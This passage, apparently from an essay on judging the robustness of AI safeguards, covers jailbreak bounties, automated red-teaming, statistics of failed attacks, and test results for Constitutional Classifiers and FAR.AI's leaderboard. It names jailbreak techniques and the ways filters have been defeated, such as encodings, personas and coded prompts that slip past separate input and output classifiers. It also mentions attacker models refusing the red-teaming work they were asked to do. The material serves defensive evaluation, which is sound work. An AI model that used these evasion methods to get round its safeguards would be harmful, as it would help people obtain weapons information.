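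xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of single-turn jailbreak templates, the AgentDojo benchmark and outside red-teaming of an early version of the model. xAI checks whether a template gets an answer to a request that the model would otherwise have refused, which avoids crediting the attack with answers the model would have given anyway. But outside testers who see only an early version can't find weaknesses that later training introduces. Repeating their successful attacks on the final version would catch some of the problem, and a short new round of testing would catch more.

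Anthropic's programme continues after release. Its 2025 report describes a bug bounty, monitoring of forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and patches that often take one to ten days. Its 2026 risk report still lists all three measures. With them in place, Anthropic expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That forecast depends on how quickly the company responds as well as how strong its filter is, so no test before release could confirm it.

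### Attacker models that refuse the work

An automated search needs a model that will write attacks, and many models refuse, so the attacker can fail before it reaches the target. With Anvil, the attacking model's own safeguards blocked nearly all its sessions when Anthropic left them on.

Testers should count an attacking model's refusals to write attacks separately from failed attacks. If the model writes only 40 of 100 requested attacks and 4 succeed, recording the 60 refusals as failures gives a success rate of 4%. But only 40 attacks reached the safeguards, so the success rate against them is 10%. Even 10% may be too low, because the attacking model probably refused the most serious requests.

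A large developer can use a version of its own model without refusal training as its attacker, or train a model specifically to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT‑Red. Either model needs tight access controls because it would be useful to a real attacker. Smaller teams can use an open-weight model that refuses less often, though it may also be a weaker attacker. They could also test their search method on a filter that guards a harmless secret, such as how to open a puzzle box, but they would still have to attack the real filter before judging its strength.

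### Patches that only memorise

A filter can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without becoming much harder to beat. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% of CyberGym tasks before the final mitigations and on none afterwards. A thorough repair would produce this result, but so would a filter that had learned to recognise only this attack.

Testers can hold some attacks back from the patch, but if they choose these at random, near copies of the same prompt may end up in both groups. Anthropic instead divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date. It used a language model to generate variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variations, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The share of harmless questions the classifier blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which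 Anthropic thought it could fix with more harmless training data.

This is good evidence that the patch did more than memorise exact prompts. It is weaker evidence that the patch would stop new attackers, because both halves came from the same exercise, some people probably contributed to both, and nobody wrote the later prompts to beat the patched classifier.

Holding out a whole attacker is a stricter test. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra so that half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the model's training data. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks and 91.5% of the cyber attacks. OpenAI reports the two halves together, but even if every failure came from the held-out attacker, Astra would have refused 94.6% of that attacker's biology prompts and 83% of its cyber prompts. The training therefore generalised to at least one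 unfamiliar attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the same biology attacks, but that comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat its earlier models.

The hardest retest is a new adaptive attack on the patched system. UK AISI ran such tests on GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each round's findings. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to mitigate these jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

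## Weighing the results when claiming robustness

UK AISI's retests of GPT-5.6 found a working attack in every round, so the developer knew the model was still vulnerable. When a retest finds nothing, the developer has to judge how strongly that result supports a claim of robustness.

A confirmed success counts fully against a claim of robustness if an attacker within the threat model could send the same input. This holds whether a gradient search, an AI agent or a person found the input. A failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that it had a good chance of succeeding, which depends on how strong the method was, how much the attacker knew about the safeguard and what resources they had. Several failed attacks are much stronger evidence than one only if they searched in different ways.

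### How much a failed attack is worth

Bayes' rule turns this into a short calculation. Let $w$ be the chance that an attack would have succeeded if the safeguard really has the weakness that worries the developer, such as a universal jailbreak. After the attack fails,

$$\text{new odds of the weakness} = \text{old odds} \times (1 - w).$$

Suppose the developer of the weapons filter thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a universal jailbreak. Replaying stored attacks might have a 10% chance of exposing it. If the replay fails, the probability of a universal jailbreak falls only to 47%, which adds little support to a claim of robustness. An adaptive search with access to the filter's scores might have an 80% chance of exposing it, and its failure would lower the probability from 50% to 17%. A confirmed success with either method would raise it to 100%.

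If ten independent attacks, each with a 10% chance of succeeding, all failed, the probability would fall to 26%. It would stay close to 47% if the ten attacks were rewordings of the same stored list, because whatever stops one will probably stop the rest.

A developer can estimate $w$ by running the same attack on a system with a known weakness, such as an earlier version of the filter that people have already broken or a copy with a deliberately planted hole. If a red team finds the hole in only two of ten such trials, its failure against the real filter is only weak evidence that the filter is robust. The estimate is rough, since a planted hole may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but it is better than assuming that a failed attack was a strong one.

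### No successes in 300 tries

A tester sends the filter 300 attack prompts, drawn at random from a large collection, and none of them works. If each prompt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. With 300 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they use it for things like side effects that nobody in a drug trial had.

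The rule requires independent trials. If the tester made the 300 prompts by rewording ten originals, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and after ten failed attacks the upper limit is 26%.

It also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and attackers don't draw prompts at random. If a filter fails only on one rare kind of input, like the system that fails once in a billion inputs, 300 random prompts will almost certainly miss the failure. An attacker who finds that kind of input will succeed every time they use it.

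Attackers can also keep trying. In the contests that Jain, Hartmann and Li ran, the rule of three would have put the success rate of a first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 below 1%. But by the fifteenth round attackers had won 7.9% of the contests, probably in part by learning from earlier attempts.

Even without learning, small chances add up quickly. An attack with a 0.1% chance per try has a

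$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries. To promise that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance, the developer would need a success rate of about 0.005% per try. Showing that with the rule of three would take about 58,000 random attempts without a single success.

However, the tries may not be independent. If a filter always classifies the same message the same way, an attacker gains nothing by resending it. Banning accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter also limits the number of tries, provided the bans work against someone who opens new accounts.

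### Constitutional Classifiers, test by test

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Several groups have attacked successive versions, and each result justified a different claim about their robustness.

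*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first large test. Over two months, 183 active participants, who knew how the system was built, spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained qualifying answers to more than six.

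This supports the claim that these participants found no universal jailbreak of that prototype, but not a claim about a product, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. It is also limited evidence about rare successes, because the rule of three, applied to 3,000 hours instead of to prompts, allows up to one universal jailbreak for every 1,000 hours of work. The number of hours is uncertain too. The researchers' best estimate, which they calibrated with participants' own reports, was 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

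One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak. It worked because of an error in how Anthropic deployed the system, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this against the classifier. But a real attacker would still have had the answers, so their robustness claim covers the classifier but not the whole system that participants attacked.

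In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration system online for a week as a public challenge, and four of 339 participants answered all eight questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and that all four succeeded in the last two days. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline one, and the other two had used several separate jailbreaks.

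After that, Anthropic could no longer claim that the demonstration system had no universal jailbreak. But the result was compatible with the earlier one. The first test was consistent with a rate of up to one success per 1,000 hours, and at that rate 3,700 hours would produce about four successes. The systems and questions differed, so this isn't a strict comparison, but the second result doesn't imply that the second system was weaker.

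Anthropic could still claim that a universal jailbreak took a lot of work, but the measured effort depends on whom one counts. The 3,700 hours cover only people who passed at least one question, while all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The challenge was also easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unpatched all week.

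Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older version judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could set up a code in the prompt and get an answer that looked innocent by itself. The new classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. To save money, the researchers screen all traffic with a cheap monitor and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. They ran bounty tests on four versions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions.

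| Version | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this result, unlike the first, concerns a system that people could use. However, the result is limited evidence of improvement. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older system. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, so a system no better than the old one would still have about a 32% chance of producing none.

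The two-stage version did better. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, which would happen only about 4% of the time at the old rate. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 4% figure applies to people like the bounty's participants, and no number of queries from them would extend it to experts with better tools.

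On 17 February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced a fully automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months to develop and was run on accounts exempt from bans, so Anthropic could still claim that the classifiers resist the attackers they are meant to stop, who have less skill and smaller budgets. Anvil has since produced universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's biological classifiers too, so any current claim about those classifiers has to be about how much effort it takes to break them.

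### Is an expensive break still a break?

The main claim of Nasr and colleagues is that a defence cannot be considered robust if even one adaptive attack defeats it, whether the attack uses gradients, reinforcement learning, search or human red-teamers.

One reason to be this strict is that robustness ought to be a property of the safeguard, while the price of an attack depends partly on the skill of whoever the tester hired. Computer security has long used a similar standard, with formal definitions of security that cover every attacker within stated limits on computing. The price of an attack can also collapse, because others can copy a jailbreak for free once somebody has found it, and better attacking models make new ones cheaper to find.

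A price is also as hard to establish as a success rate. If $c(a)$ is what attacker $a$ must spend to break in, the price that matters is the lowest,

$$C = \min_{a \in A} c(a).$$

An attack that succeeds for $300 proves that $C$ is at most $300, but a failure after spending $14,000 proves only that this attacker needs more than that, because someone else may know a cheaper method.

One reason to measure the effort an attack takes is that almost every safeguard fails the strict test. Davies (2025), a researcher at UK AISI, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every system tested could be broken, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. These models fail the strict test both before and after the change, although many attackers who would spend 10 minutes would give up before 7 hours. A buyer choosing between two products, or a developer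 deciding whether a new filter is worth adding, needs a measure that shows such differences.

The effort an attack requires can also inform an estimate of harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In the example, a developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters this estimate, along with evidence about what the AI system could help people do, into a model of how many people would put in that much effort.

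In an invented example of the calculation, 200 people try to misuse a model each year, of whom 40 would keep going for 10 hours and two for 100 hours. If a better filter raises the time needed to jailbreak the model from 10 hours to 100, the number who get through falls from 40 to two. But if one of those two posts the jailbreak online, the time falls to a few minutes and all 200 may get through. The safety case therefore requires the developer to keep watching for new attacks after release, for example through a bounty, and to respond if the estimated risk becomes too high.

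The strict standard is better for researchers who propose a new defence, because others will rely on that defence against attackers nobody has thought of yet. A developer deciding whether to release a product has to consider how much effort an attack takes, since waiting for a safeguard that no adaptive attack can break may mean waiting forever. The developer should then describe the safeguard as taking a lot of effort to break with the methods tried, rather than as "robust". Anvil's request counts are one measure of this effort.

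### What FAR.AI's prices measure

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published jailbreak prices for four companies' flagship models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas, encodings and fictional documents, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team tested every attack separately in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each attack had to pass three stages for a given model and area:

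1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests.
2. It had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set of 72.

This sequence saves money because most attacks fail on the first eight requests. The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one area.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
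|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The two low prices are solid evidence against those safeguards, since each rests on many successes, but they are less reliable as estimates of what an attacker would pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, which is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated, with a correction for near-duplicates, that an attacker would pay $206 to find just one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, or $954 if they skipped the cheap first stage. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models deserves more trust than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under every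 setting the researchers tried.

The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, at most about 3 in 1,000 such attacks do, so an attacker would need at least about 333 tries on average to find one that works. The researchers converted that into dollars. The result is closer to a lower limit on the average cost, though they present it as the least an attacker would have to spend. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 tries.

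More importantly, the $14,200 figure applies only to an attacker who combines these 67 building blocks without learning from the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to those replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well against the strongest safeguards. The universal cyber jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 don't contradict this result, because OpenAI had worked to fix them. But the figure is a poor guide to what an expert would need to spend.

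Grading errors also make the zeros harder to interpret. In a check against human labels, the automated graders missed 33% of successful biological jailbreaks. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because ten expert attacks did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that their biological safeguards are better than their other safeguards.

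FAR.AI calls the set of attacks a minimal standard and rightly concludes more from a failure than from a pass. A model that fails can be broken by known techniques that take few resources and that its competitors already block, whereas passing shows only that a model has met the minimum, which the launch statement says is "not a certificate of safety".

### Writing the claim

Whether $14,200 or 50 hours is enough depends on what the safeguard is for. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore asks developers to first state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume. Developers then list the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time. Next, they gather evidence, which outsiders either produce or review, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they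 decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A robustness claim can include most of this information in a few lines. Suppose the weapons filter, whose release the developer delayed after it failed a retest, later passes a full new round of testing. The developer could then publish the following claim, whose details are all invented for illustration.

| Part of the claim | What the developer states |
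|---|---|
| System version | Filter 2.3 with the chat model of 4 May, using the released settings |
| Threat model | People with basic science training who want help with biological weapons and can copy published jailbreaks |
| Access | Attackers have a chat window; testers also had the weights, the filter's scores and its design |
| Methods | Stored and transferred attacks, gradient search on the filter, adaptive search, and six people, three of whom started without the findings |
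| Budgets | 500 GPU-hours, 40,000 automated messages and 144 hours of human work |
| Success rule | One method gets at least 20 of 40 questions answered, as confirmed by two biologists |
| Result | The best method got 14 answers; the filter blocked 17 of 1,000 harmless questions |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or sooner if the filter or chat model changes or somebody confirms a universal jailbreak |

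This shows readers what would refute the claim and which attackers it doesn't cover. Anyone worried about attacks by a well-funded laboratory can tell that 144 hours of human work is not enough. The result includes the best method's score as well as the pass, because a reader who thinks ten answers are enough to do harm would be alarmed by 14.

Developers are most likely to omit a claim's expiry. A claim can go out of date because attackers improve, the developer changes the system, or a new model gives more dangerous answers when jailbroken. The last condition in the table also depends on the developer hearing about new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A developer without a reporting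 channel might keep repeating a claim that outsiders know is false.

Published claims often leave out several of these parts. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that their systems "provide robust protection against universal jailbreak attempts". Anthropic's summary for general readers is more careful, with "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", but it leaves the word "yet" to do the work of an expiry date. Rewritten to fit the model, the claim would be:

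> We tested the production classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bounty participants, who could send prompts and read the replies, spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. We counted a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to all eight of our questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though one attack got answers to more than five questions. The classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This result does not cover experts with automated tools, who broke an earlier version. It stops applying when we change the classifiers or the model, or when somebody publishes a stronger attack on classifiers of this kind.

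Under that last condition, the claim would have expired about a month after the paper appeared, when UK AISI published its automated attack.
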